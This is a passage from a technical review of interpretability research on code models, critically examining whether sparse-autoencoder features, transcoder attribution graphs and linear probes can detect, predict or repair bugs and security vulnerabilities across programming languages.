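Results also varied by language. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.97 for steppers in Python but only 0.68 in JavaScript, although it detected gatherers well in all four languages. Vasson and colleagues trained every detector on all the languages together, so these results don't test transfer. If anything, they are discouraging, since the probe detected JavaScript steppers poorly even though its training data included JavaScript.

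The evidence for transfer is more direct for human languages. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that classifiers built on dictionary features carry over from one language to another. This result may not extend to bugs in code, because a bug may stop being one when the code is translated into another programming language, while a translated sentence normally keeps its meaning.

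### Errors that do not translate

Even very simple expressions can be mistakes in one language and acceptable in another:

| Code | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a misspelled local variable | Error when it runs | Error when it runs | Compiler rejects it |
| 1 / 0 | Error | Gives Infinity | Error |
| "1" + 2 | Error | Gives "12" | Gives "12" |
| items[-1], where items is a list or array | Gives the last item | Gives "undefined" | Error |

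A typo is one of the easiest cases for transfer because an undefined name is an error in most languages. The other rows are harder cases. A feature that fires on "1" + 2 in all three languages has carried over in one sense, but its firing in JavaScript and Java may be a false alarm. An ideal bug feature would take into account both the expression and the rules of the language it is written in.

Some vulnerabilities in one language have no real counterpart in another. C lets a program write past the end of a block of memory, which is called a buffer overflow, while ordinary Python checks the position and raises an error. Translating a buffer overflow into Python therefore turns a security hole into a crash, or removes it if the Python version uses a list that grows automatically. Similarly, a missing call to free cannot occur in a language with garbage collection, which frees unused memory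 automatically. A feature for overflows that never activates on Python code may therefore be correct.

Injection flaws such as SQL injection are less specific to one language, because they can occur wherever a program, such as a database or a shell, interprets a user's text as commands. Python, Java and PHP join strings differently, but the path from the user to the interpreter is the same. A feature should work in all three if it responds to that path, but not if it responds to Python's string formatting.

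*Peer Pressure* (2026) has some numbers on this for detectors of vulnerable code, though not for features inside them. It measured how well detection of three kinds of flaw carried over between applications in different languages. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe code that the detector leaves alone, so guessing gets 50%:

| Flaw | Balanced accuracy on unseen applications |
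|---|---|
| Path traversal: a crafted file name reaches files outside the intended folder | 68.0% |
| Cross-site scripting: an attacker's text runs as code in a visitor's browser | 64.7% |
| Missing authorization: nothing checks whether the user may do this | 61.7% |

*Peer Pressure* attributes the order to what is visible in the code. Path traversal ends in a recognisable file operation in any language. Cross-site scripting depends on the system that builds the web page, which differed between the applications. Missing authorization is the absence of a check, so a detector has nothing in particular to recognise. This explanation is plausible, but the gaps are small, and *Peer Pressure* warns that such rankings change from one model to another.

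### A test with translated minimal pairs

A direct test would choose a bug feature in one language and measure it in others. It could work like this:

1. Take correct programs that exist in several languages. Kargaran and colleagues assembled 581 code snippets in seven languages, with the same structure and variable names in each.
2. Put the same error into every version, and run both members of each pair to confirm that only the altered one fails. For a vulnerability, the check is an attack that works on only one of them.
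3. Choose the feature and its alarm threshold using only the Python pairs, and then leave both fixed.
4. Measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately in each of the other languages.
5. Choose another feature using the target language's own pairs. The difference between the two features' scores is the cost of transfer.

Suppose that the feature catches 80% of the buggy Python programs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct ones. These are invented results for Java:

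| Recall in Java | False alarms in Java | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 6% | The feature carries over |
| 30% | 5% | It mostly covers Python errors |
| 95% | 90% | It fires on nearly all Java code |

A test on buggy programs alone would rank the last case as the best. This can happen with real detectors. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that behaved almost identically in two languages but were useless in both, with false-alarm rates in one setting of 0.995 on Java and 0.986 on Python.

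The threshold also needs care, because a feature can be more active on the buggy program in every pair without being a reliable way to classify a program on its own. For example, its activations might be 9 on a buggy program and 8 on the corrected version, and 4 and 3 on another such pair. Any threshold low enough to flag the buggy program at 4 also flags the correct program at 8.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found a similar pattern in eight code models. They took the average difference between vulnerable and fixed C programs as a direction. In 87–88% of new pairs, the vulnerable program lay further along this direction than the fixed one, but a linear probe that judged programs one at a time had an AUROC of at most 0.65. If a feature is more active on Java than on Python, a threshold set on Python will fail on Java even when the feature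 still ranks vulnerable programs above fixed ones, so the test should report both ranking and threshold accuracy.

The result also depends on where in the program the researcher reads the feature. A transformer processes text from left to right, so its activations at a variable's name may not yet reflect the expression that makes the line wrong. When Vasson and colleagues edited programs to change a variable's role, linear probes at the name itself barely distinguished the versions, ranking 50–59% of pairs correctly. Probes at a mention of the variable inserted after the edited statement ranked 86–92% correctly. A fair test would read every language at a comparable point after the error. Otherwise, differences in word order between languages could look like a failure to transfer.

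Two further controls would make a positive result more convincing. The first is to include distant languages, since C++ and Java share so much syntax that a feature could carry over between them on surface cues alone. The second is to test expressions such as `1 / 0` and `"1" + 2`, which are errors in some languages but not in others. If a feature represents errors rather than odd-looking code, its response to these expressions should change with the language.

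A limited search found no published study that has run this test on a bug feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) tests dictionary features on bugs, but only in Java. Vasson and colleagues have dictionary features, several languages and carefully edited programs, and they list transfer to unseen languages as future work. Running the test with their benchmark would require replacing variable roles with real bugs and training detectors on one language at a time.

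## Can features predict and repair a model's own coding errors?

A model's own mistakes are convenient for studying error features because researchers don't need to plant bugs. They can have the model write hundreds of programs and test each one. Tahimic and Cheng did this with Gemma 2 2B and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of about 1,000 short exercises. The model wrote one program per exercise at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next token. A program counted as correct if it passed all three of the exercise's tests. The researchers used 50% of the exercises to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% to measure results.

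Each prompt contained a description of the task, the three tests and the line "# Solution:". Tahimic and Cheng read the features at the last token of this prompt, before the model had written any code, so their error-predicting feature cannot be responding to a bug. At best, it reflects something about the exercise that makes failure likely, such as an unfamiliar task. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, fires on a typo that is already in the text.

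A forecast of failure could still be useful, for example if a programming tool used it to send risky exercises to a larger model. Linear probes can make the same kind of forecast. Researchers can get closer to the errors themselves by reading features while the model writes. *CorrSteer* (2025) does this by selecting features whose activations on generated tokens correlate with correct answers.

### Two ways to choose a feature

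Tahimic and Cheng searched public dictionaries for all 26 layers of the model. They first dropped every feature that fires on more than 2% of a sample of general text, then scored the rest in two ways. To predict errors, they wanted a feature that is more active before wrong programs than before right ones, and they measured this with a t-statistic:

t = (μ_wrong − μ_right) / √(σ²_wrong / N_wrong + σ²_right / N_right)

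Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's nonzero activations in each group, and N is the number of programs in the group. Swapping the two means gives the score for predicting correct programs.

For steering, they wanted a feature that is on for one group and off for the other, so they used a separation score:

s = f_right − f_wrong

where f is the share of programs in a group for which the feature fires at all. Again, swapping the terms gives the score for the opposite feature.

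The two scores can differ sharply for the same feature. Suppose a feature fires before every program, with a mean activation of 6 before 300 wrong programs and 5 before 100 right ones, and a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Its t-statistic is 1 / √(16/300 + 16/100), or about 2.2, but its separation score is zero because it is always active.

The researchers took the highest-scoring feature for each of four purposes:

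| Purpose | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a wrong program | 19 | t = 5.68 |
| Predict a right program | 16 | t = 5.09 |
| Steer toward right programs | 16 | s = 0.221 |
| Steer toward wrong programs | 25 | s = 0.201 |

A feature with a separation score of 0.221 is far from switch-like, the term Tahimic and Cheng use for features with high separation. A feature that fires before 50% of correct programs and 28% of incorrect ones would get about the same score.

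The t-statistics are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search covered roughly 400,000 features (about 16,000 in each layer). Even if none of them were related to correctness, the largest t-statistic would probably be between 4 and 5. The published formula also overstates t for features that fire rarely, since it takes the mean over nonzero activations but uses the total number of programs as the sample size. If a feature fires on a quarter of the programs, its t-statistic is twice as large as it should be. The results on the held-out exercises are therefore much more informative than the t-statistics used to select the features.

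### The error predictor flags almost everything

On those exercises, the error predictor had the precision of 0.703, recall of 0.985 and F1 of 0.821 mentioned earlier. Tahimic and Cheng give the model's pass rate as 29.9%, and their percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, 272 wrong and 116 right. With those totals, only one set of whole numbers matches the published precision and recall:

| | Wrong programs | Right programs |
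|---|---|---|
| Feature predicts an error | 268 | 113 |
| Feature predicts no error | 4 | 3 |

The feature flags 381 of the 388 programs, and four of the seven it doesn't flag are wrong. Flagging every program would give a precision of 272/388, or 0.701, and an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's. Given how many programs fail, the main evidence for the claim that the feature predicts errors "reliably" doesn't support it.

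The AUROC of about 0.6 is better evidence that the feature contains some information. With this many programs, a useless feature would have an AUROC within about 0.06 of 0.5 most of the time, so 0.6 is probably not luck. But the signal is weak, and at the chosen threshold the feature is barely better than chance.

The feature for predicting right programs had a precision of 0.362, a recall of 0.828 and an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng read the gap between 0.821 and 0.504 as an asymmetry in the model, which on their account represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. There is a simpler explanation. Wrong programs are more than twice as common as right ones, so any detector of wrong programs starts with a much higher F1:

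| Predictor | Published F1 | F1 of always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Right programs | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Compared with this baseline, the supposedly failed predictor is the better of the two. Its scores are consistent with 265 programs predicted to be correct, of which 96 are. Of the remaining 123 programs, 103 are wrong. Flagging those 123 as errors would give a precision of 0.84, well above the 0.70 from flagging every program, but would catch only 38% of the errors. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, which is further evidence against a large asymmetry.

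The researchers also raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. The error predictor's F1 rose from 0.821 at temperature 0 to as much as 0.986 at higher temperatures, and they concluded that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is. But temperature only affects how the model picks tokens after it has read the prompt, so the feature's activation at the last prompt token is the same at every temperature. Only the generated programs, and therefore the share that fail, can change. A predictor that labels every program wrong would score 0.986 if about 97% of them were wrong, and that failure rate would not be surprising for a small model at temperature 1.4.

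### Steering breaks more programs than it fixes

To steer the model toward correct programs, Tahimic and Cheng added the chosen feature's direction, multiplied by 29, to the residual stream. One exercise was to write a program that counts how often each character occurs in a string. The unsteered model's program returned a table in which every count was zero. The steered model repaired this error by writing a working loop that counts the characters.

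Such repairs were rare. Steering fixed 11 of the 272 wrong programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of the 116 correct ones (14.66%), so constant steering reduced the number of correct programs from 116 to 110. Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose the steering strength of 29 to maximise the share of wrong programs fixed, without counting the damage to correct ones. Weaker steering might have given a better balance between programs fixed and programs broken.

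The steering experiments had two baselines, no intervention and steering with a control feature that doesn't distinguish right from wrong programs. The first comparison is too easy to pass, because at temperature 0 a model left alone writes the same programs again, so it fixes 0% and breaks 0%. The control feature is more useful but not well matched, because it comes from layer 1 and the steering features come from layers 16 and 25. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so steering by the same amount can have quite different effects at different layers. A feature from layer 16 that fires equally often before right and wrong programs would have been a fairer control.

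Steering toward wrong programs failed more obviously. The search for a good strength selected 287, nearly ten times larger, and the model filled its code with repeated 8s. Tahimic and Cheng accept that the separation score had not identified a useful feature.

### Removing a direction from the weights

In another experiment, they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along a given direction. If o is a vector that some block would have added to the residual stream and d is the direction, with length one, the altered block adds

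o_new = o − (o · d) d

Removing the direction that steers toward correct programs broke 83.6% of the programs the model had previously got right (97 of 116). Removing the control feature's direction broke 19.0% (22 of 116). The researchers conclude that the first direction is necessary for generating correct code.

The direction seems to be necessary for writing code, but perhaps not for making it correct. The altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and its comments still fit the task. It appears to have lost the ability to write code, which would make it fail every test even if it still processed the exercise correctly. A direction for "start writing the function now" would produce the same result.

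The method also weakens features that overlap with the one it removes. In the invented dictionary from the first section, the direction for an undefined name, (0.6, 0.8, 0), overlaps with the one for Python code, (1, 0, 0). Removing the undefined-name direction turns a Python contribution of (3, 0, 0) into (1.92, −1.44, 0), so the Python feature loses over a third of its strength. This kind of damage may account for some of the 97 broken programs.

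Removing the direction that steers toward wrong programs fixed 6 of the wrong programs (2.2%), while removing the control direction, which is unrelated to correctness, fixed 15 (5.5%). Removing the control also fixed more programs than the best steering feature, which fixed 11. Removal and steering aren't directly comparable, but some wrong programs appear to be near misses that almost any disturbance can make pass. To support a claim that a feature repairs code, it has to fix more programs than such disturbances would by chance.

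### Attention to the tests

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changes the model's attention. They calculated how attention from the last token of the prompt, in the steered layer, was split between the description, the tests and the line that introduces the solution. Steering toward correct programs raised the tests' share by 14.60 percentage points, and steering toward incorrect programs lowered it by 12.69. The description's share fell in both cases, by less than 8 points.

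From this they infer that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests, and they advise programmers to put concrete examples before long descriptions. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment is weak support for it. The push toward wrong programs was strong enough to ruin the output, so it may have disturbed attention in many ways (the share going to the introductory line rose by 17.54 points). The push toward right programs increased attention to the tests, but fewer programs passed them. A more direct experiment would give the model the same exercises with more tests or longer descriptions and count how many it solves.

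### The same features after instruction tuning

All of these results come from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained only to continue text. Tahimic and Cheng then tried the same features on the instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow requests. That version solved 38.4% of the exercises. The error predictor's F1 was 0.772, and steering fixed 7 of the 239 wrong programs (2.93%).

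The researchers see this as a sign that instruction tuning reuses mechanisms from the base model, and the steering feature does still have some effect. But a predictor that always flags an error would now have an F1 of 0.762, which exceeds the 0.75 they treat as the mark of reliability. An F1 of 0.772 is weak evidence that the predictor survived tuning, because it is not clear that it predicted errors well before tuning.

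### Steering only when the alarm goes off

Since constant steering does more harm than good, Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the error predictor flags a likely failure. If the predictor were accurate enough, correct programs would be left unchanged and steering could only help.

The paper's own predictor can't do this. It marks only seven programs as correct, three of them rightly, so selective steering would treat the other 381 just as constant steering does. Even if those three were all among the 17 programs that constant steering breaks, selective steering would still break 14 and fix at most 11, a net loss of at least three programs.

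It is possible to work out how good the alarm would need to be. Suppose that q is the share of flagged programs that are wrong, and that steering fixes and breaks flagged programs at the same rates as before. It helps on balance only if

0.0404 q > 0.1466 (1 − q)

which requires q to be above 0.78. The error predictor's precision is 0.70. The silence of the other predictor, at 0.84, would be good enough, but steering those 123 programs would fix about four and break about three. That is a gain of roughly one program in 388.

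Even with a perfect alarm, this steering feature would fix only the 11 programs and break none, raising the pass rate from 29.9% to 32.7%. Asking the model for another attempt when the alarm went off, or asking a better model, would probably work better. The proposal therefore needs both a much better predictor and a much better way of repairing code. A more precise alarm would be useful even without the steering.

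### Judging each line from a graph of features

A single feature at the end of the prompt may provide too little information. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, tried to judge a program line by line from the whole pattern of active features and how they influence one another. They adapted a method that Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had developed to detect mistakes in arithmetic and logic.

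The method relies on transcoders. Whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output from a few features. This makes it possible to follow a computation from one feature to the next. For each line of code, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Replace every feed-forward block with its transcoder. Transcoders are imperfect, so add the part they miss back in as a separate term, which keeps the model's output unchanged.
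2. Run the model and record which features are active. Then hold the attention patterns and the scaling inside each layer fixed, so that the remaining influence of one feature on another is linear.
3. Draw an arrow from each feature i to each later feature j that it influences, with the weight wᵢⱼ = aᵢ (vⱼ · J vᵢ). Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is the direction it writes, J describes how the fixed parts of the model carry that direction forward, and vⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the part in brackets is 0.5, it adds 2 to the later feature's input.
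4. Work backwards from up to ten likely next tokens, and discard the nodes that contribute little to them.
5. Summarise what is left, called an attribution graph, as a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features, their mean and maximum activation, how many lie in each layer, how densely the arrows connect them, and the influence of the terms that the transcoders missed.
6. Train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the line is right. He and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each one corrects the mistakes of those before it.

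The classifier therefore has no information about what any feature represents. It gives the same output for a graph with 900 active features whether they concern loops or recipes, if the other statistics match. Its success would show that errors leave traces in the model's activity, but not that the model has a feature for bugs.

He and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with MBPP for Python and translated versions of its exercises for Java and C++. They compared the method with eight baselines, most of which turn the model's output probabilities into a measure of confidence:

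| Language | Share of lines that are wrong | Best baseline, AUROC | CodeCircuit, AUROC | Right lines flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 78% |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 80% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 81% |

An AUROC of 0.80 is far better than Tahimic and Cheng's 0.6, although the tasks are different. But going by the last column, if 184 of 1,000 lines of Python are wrong, an alarm that catches 95% of them would flag about 175 wrong lines and 635 correct ones. Its precision would be 0.22, barely above the 0.18 from flagging every line.

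### What the classifier may have learned instead

He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each line as right or wrong, rather than running the programs. They told it that once a line violates the task, every later line must count as wrong too. Late lines are therefore much more likely to be labelled wrong than early ones, whatever they contain.

A classifier could exploit that without detecting any errors. Suppose half of all programs contain a violation, each program has ten lines, and the first violation is equally likely to be on any of them. Ranking the lines by line number alone then gives an AUROC of about 0.71, which is above the actual result for Java and almost equal to the one for C++.

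The graph statistics can easily reveal a line's position. One of them, the total number of active features across the text, tends to grow as the text gets longer, and He and colleagues list it among the measures that differ most visibly between right and wrong lines. The confidence baselines don't reveal position as directly, which might be why they do so badly. The method's AUROC also rises from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grow from 10 to 30 lines. The researchers attribute this to the richer activity in longer programs, but position would also become a better clue if longer programs more often contain an error.

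None of this proves that the classifier relies on position. A baseline that sees only the line number would show whether it does, as would a test on programs of the same length with the error always on the same line. The paper also does not explain how the researchers divided the lines into training and test sets. If lines from one program ended up in both, the classifier could partly recognise the program.

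The choice of baselines also favours the graphs. All eight baselines apply a fixed formula to the model's outputs or activations, while the graph classifier learns from labeled lines. A linear probe trained on the same labels would be a more natural baseline. Zhao and colleagues did include trained probes in their study of reasoning errors, but these reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on arithmetic, against 0.92 for the graphs.

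That comparison may not carry over to code, where simple directions in the activations can do quite well. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro et al., 2025) used one to rank a model's candidate programs. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) found that the best kind of direction for one benchmark picked the right program out of four 71–77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No single method was best on both of the paper's benchmarks, so a probe would also take some work. But without a probe for comparison, we can't tell how much the compute-intensive graphs add.

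The graphs take considerable computation because each one requires tracing influences backwards through the whole model, and He and colleagues skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. Zhao and colleagues regard their own version as a scientific instrument that is too slow for practical checking. For exercises such as those in MBPP, running the tests takes far less computation and gives a definite answer.

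### One error signature or many?

He and colleagues argue that errors have a universal structure that does not depend on the programming language. To test this, they trained the classifier on one language and applied it to the others. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.62, compared with 0.68–0.80 when trained and tested on the same language. They note that it always beat one of the confidence baselines. On C++, however, a stronger baseline scored 0.59, which equaled the score of the classifier trained on Java and exceeded that of the one trained on Python.

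The signal looks mostly specific to each language, with a little in common. Zhao and colleagues concluded something similar about reasoning. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored only 0.57 on mathematical word problems, and one trained on true-or-false logic scored 0.44. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems, though not on logic. One detector may therefore cover several kinds of error, but only if it is trained on examples of each.

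### Repairing a binary search

The most interesting result in *CodeCircuit* is a single repair to a binary search the model wrote. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, `low` and `high`. The model's loop ran as long as `low` was less than or equal to `high`. When the middle element was too large, the code set `high = mid`, but this loop needs `high = mid − 1`.

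The mistake can make the program run forever. Suppose the list contains only 5 and the program is looking for 2. Both low and high start at 0, so mid is also 0. The element there is too large, so the program sets high to 0, which leaves it unchanged, and repeats the same step endlessly. With high = mid − 1, high becomes −1 and the loop ends.

The classifier flagged the faulty line. He and colleagues traced the error to a transcoder feature in the middle layers, which they interpret as a "greedy matching" habit. When they clamped the feature at zero and reran the model, it wrote high = mid − 1. They also mention successful repairs made by amplifying features that were not active enough.

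Clamping at zero is a cleaner intervention than the −5 times the maximum that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude's code-error feature, since it only removes the feature's contribution. But the feature may not represent errors at all. Programmers commonly write binary search in two ways, one with the loop condition low ≤ high and the update high = mid − 1, the other with low < high and high = mid. The model had mixed them up. The feature may promote the second version, in which case clamping it at zero would break a program that uses that version correctly. He and colleagues do not report how many repairs they attempted, and they give no results for clamping other features or for programs that were already right.

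A similar repair by Zhao and colleagues makes this reading more plausible, because its feature has a clearer meaning. When Llama 3.1 8B worked out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The researchers found a highly active feature for multiplication in the last layer and clamped it at zero. The model then added 7 to get 21 and went on to the right answer, 147. Multiplication is not an error in itself, and the model would need the same feature one step later. The researchers present the case as a proof of concept, not a general solution.

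In both repairs, the researchers already knew what was wrong and looked for a feature behind that particular mistake. This is closer to debugging by hand than to improving code by turning down an "error" feature. It could help a developer understand why a model keeps making a certain mistake, but only after someone has found the mistake.

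## Can features tell vulnerable functions from patched ones?

When programmers fix a bug, the project's history usually keeps the function from both before and after the fix. The two versions often differ by only a line or two, so they are close to minimal pairs. Researchers can run a model on both versions, without having it generate any text, and check whether its features activate differently.

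### Three collections of Java bugs

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* applies this idea to bugs that lie within a single Java function. The method has four steps:

1. Run each function through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, or Google's Gemma 2B. Convert the residual stream after one layer into features with a public dictionary, which has 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma.
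2. For each feature j, compute the average size of its change between the two versions of a function, over the N training pairs: Δⱼ = (1/N) Σ |fⱼ(buggy) − fⱼ(patched)|.
3. Keep the k features with the largest Δ.
4. Train a random forest on those features to label single functions as buggy or patched. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, each trained on a random part of the data.

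The researchers put a random 80% of each dataset into training and the other 20% into testing. The test-set sizes below follow from that split:

| Dataset | Source of the bugs | Pairs | Test functions | Best reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | Fixes made in 2023 in open-source projects | 90 | about 36 | 0.89 (Gemma) |
| Defects4J | Real bugs from 17 open-source projects | 488 | about 195 | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
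| HumanEval | Bugs inserted on purpose into short exercises | 162 | about 65 | 0.67 (Gemma) |

The baselines were three language models fine-tuned as classifiers (GraphCodeBERT, which was trained on code, and two sizes of the general-purpose ModernBERT), plus random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on weighted word counts. The Gemma features beat the baselines on every dataset, in both accuracy and F1. But the fine-tuned models were not hard to beat, because they had up to 345 million parameters and, on GitBug-Java, only about 144 functions to learn from. The study did not include a linear probe on the full activations, so it doesn't show whether the dictionary itself contributed anything.

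The ranking and the forest both use the bug labels. The paper describes the method as free of task-specific supervision, but that is true only of the language model and the dictionary.

The ranking in step 2 also has a weakness, because it ignores the direction of each change. Suppose one feature rises by 4 in half the fixes and falls by 4 in the other half, while another falls by 1 in every fix. The first gets Δ = 4 and the second Δ = 1, although only the second helps identify the buggy version. The ranking therefore favours features that react strongly to edits of any kind, and the forest has to select the ones that react to errors.

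In one of the paper's examples, a function builds a PostgreSQL database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. Feature 6111 in GPT-2 Small is more active around the code that joins the pieces of the address, which the researchers take as a sign that the model can locate the risky region. But the patched version joins the same pieces, so the feature may simply respond to code that builds strings.

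### What the Java scores can support

Each dataset has one patched function for every buggy one, so a detector that labels every function buggy has an F1 of 0.67, which equals the best score on HumanEval. A forest that classifies two functions in three correctly could get the same F1, so the score doesn't show whether the forest learned to detect bugs.

The headline score of 0.89 comes from testing about 36 functions, so it corresponds to roughly four mistakes, for example catching 16 of 18 buggy functions and raising two false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for 32 correct out of 36 is about 0.75 to 0.96. Even the low end is well above guessing, so a single test with this result would be decent evidence that the features carry some information.

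However, the researchers tried every layer of both models with various values of k, and they describe only a training set and a test set. They chose the features on the training pairs, which is good practice, but they probably chose the best layer and k by test score. If 20 forests were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, there would be about a 50% chance that the best of them got at least 32 of the 36 functions right. Forests trained on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect, but there were more than 20 combinations.

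The Defects4J result is more reliable. With about 195 test functions, the margin of error is roughly 0.06 either way, so the score stays above 0.67. The result comes from GPT-2 Small, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that features from Gemma consistently do better.

It is also unclear whether the two versions of a function were always on the same side of the split. The instructions for the study's code (rufimelo99, *SAE-Java-Bug-Detection*) mention a script that generates the training indices but don't explain how it treats pairs. The ranking needs complete training pairs, which suggests that the researchers split the data by pair. Melo and colleagues, including four of the Java study's five authors, later warned that separating pairs can leak information, and they kept each pair together.

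A leak between the training and test sets would not necessarily raise the score. If a buggy function is in the training set and its nearly identical patched version is in the test set, a forest that has memorised the buggy function will tend to misclassify the patched one as buggy. Keeping each pair in the same set would rule out this leak. Keeping each project in the same set would be stricter, since fixes within a project may be similar.

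The researchers also trained forests on one dataset and tested them on another. They report the relative change in F1:

Δ = (F1 on the new dataset − F1 on the original dataset) / F1 on the original dataset

They treat a Δ near zero as a sign of strong transfer. By that standard, a detector that labels everything "buggy" transfers perfectly, because its F1 is 0.67 on every balanced dataset. A forest that drops from 0.89 to 0.75 is better on both datasets but gets a Δ of −0.16. The forests based on GPT-2 Small dropped more than the fine-tuned models when moved to HumanEval. Otherwise, the feature-based forests held up about as well as the fine-tuned models, and better when moved from HumanEval to GitBug-Java. That last comparison is weak, because a forest with an F1 of 0.67 or less on HumanEval has little room to drop.

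The paper lists two threats to validity. The first is the concern about untrained transformers mentioned earlier, which means the features may reflect only superficial patterns in the code. The second is the cost of training a dictionary for any model that lacks a public one. The paper also acknowledges that classifying code only as buggy or safe may overstate how closely the features match real kinds of bugs. It doesn't discuss the size of the test sets or the choice of layer, which are at least as serious.

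### Bugs are not vulnerabilities

The paper's results are best read as results about bugs, because its three datasets collect bugs in general, mostly for research on automatic repair. The paper opens with buffer overflows and SQL injection and often calls the patched code "safe" or "secure", but it gives no reason for treating the bugs in its datasets as security flaws. The misplaced slash, a typical example, can produce a malformed address but doesn't obviously help an attacker. Ordinary Java, like Python, also rules out the classic buffer overflow.

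Melo and colleagues used real vulnerabilities, but with linear probes instead of dictionary features. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C functions from security fixes. Probes that classified single functions as vulnerable or not had an AUROC of at most 0.65. Probes that distinguished between two kinds of flaw, in functions that were all vulnerable, had a median AUROC of 0.88.

Naming the type of flaw is easier than telling a vulnerable function from its patched version, because different flaws occur in different sorts of code. A feature for copying memory would help separate buffer overflows from SQL injection, but it would help little in separating a buffer overflow from its fix, because the patched function copies memory too. The probes also did much worse, at 0.58–0.72, on pairs of similar memory errors. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the F1 of 0.89 on Java, but they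 come from far more data and stricter splits, so the Java score looks optimistic as a guide to vulnerabilities.

### SAGE and the drowned signal

To explain such weak results, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that a model's activations do contain information about vulnerabilities, but that much stronger activity related to the code's syntax and ordinary function masks it. They call this signal submersion.

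The difference between vulnerable and safe functions can be measured by comparing two vectors at each layer. The first, s, is the mean activation over all functions, and the second, v, is the mean for vulnerable functions minus the mean for safe ones. In the deeper layers, v is less than 5% as long as s. That ratio doesn't make detection difficult by itself, because s is the same for every function and a classifier can subtract it. For example, if safe functions average 100 along some direction, vulnerable ones average 102, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is only about 2% of the mean activation, but it is four standard deviations wide, so the groups are easy to separate.

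Their other measure, a signal-to-noise ratio, is more informative because it compares the gap with the spread inside each group:

SNR = (difference between the group means)² / (variance of vulnerable + variance of safe)

In the example, the SNR is 4 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 8. Shan and colleagues found that the SNR rises over the early layers and falls in the deep ones, and their detector for CodeLlama 7B did best at layers 4–8 out of 32. Melo and colleagues saw less sign of this decline. Their share of correctly ranked pairs stayed high from layer 3 to layer 23 and fell to 70% only at the final layer, so much of the information may survive to quite deep layers.

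SAGE tries to recover the signal with a dictionary trained for the purpose. It works as follows:

1. Run each function through an unmodified model and save the activation vector at the last token, for every layer.
2. At each layer, train a JumpReLU dictionary with 16 times as many features as the vector has dimensions. At the same time, train a linear classifier that reads the features and predicts whether the function is vulnerable.
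3. Add the classifier's errors to the dictionary's usual loss, so that they also shape the features: loss = reconstruction loss + 0.5 × sparsity penalty + classification loss.
4. Use the layer with the clearest separation.

SAGE uses bug labels to train its dictionary, rewarding features that separate vulnerable code from safe code. The dictionary is in effect the middle layer of a supervised classifier, so its bug features exist partly because of that training. Researchers train general dictionaries without bug labels, so a bug feature in one of them is some evidence that the model already represented that kind of bug separately.

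The dictionary is also very large for its data. CodeLlama 7B has 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary has 16 times as many features (65,536), but each training set has fewer than 20,000 functions or files, each supplying a single vector. Many features could therefore represent only a handful of training examples. Shan and colleagues reached 95% of the detector's peak performance with about 220 features, which shows that the useful information is concentrated, but not that each of those features has a meaning. They leave translating the features into explanations to future work.

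### Where SAGE works and where it does not

The researchers tested SAGE on three datasets. BigVul and PrimeVul contain C and C++ functions. One in 18 test functions is vulnerable in BigVul, and one in 45 in PrimeVul. For both datasets, the researchers removed training functions that closely resembled test functions. PreciseBugs contains whole files in 13 languages, and its test files are dated after January 2023.

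They mainly report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for a guesser, including one that always gives the same answer. These are the results for CodeLlama 7B, with the strongest competitor on any model in the last row:

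| Detector | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Same, but no labels in the dictionary's training | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
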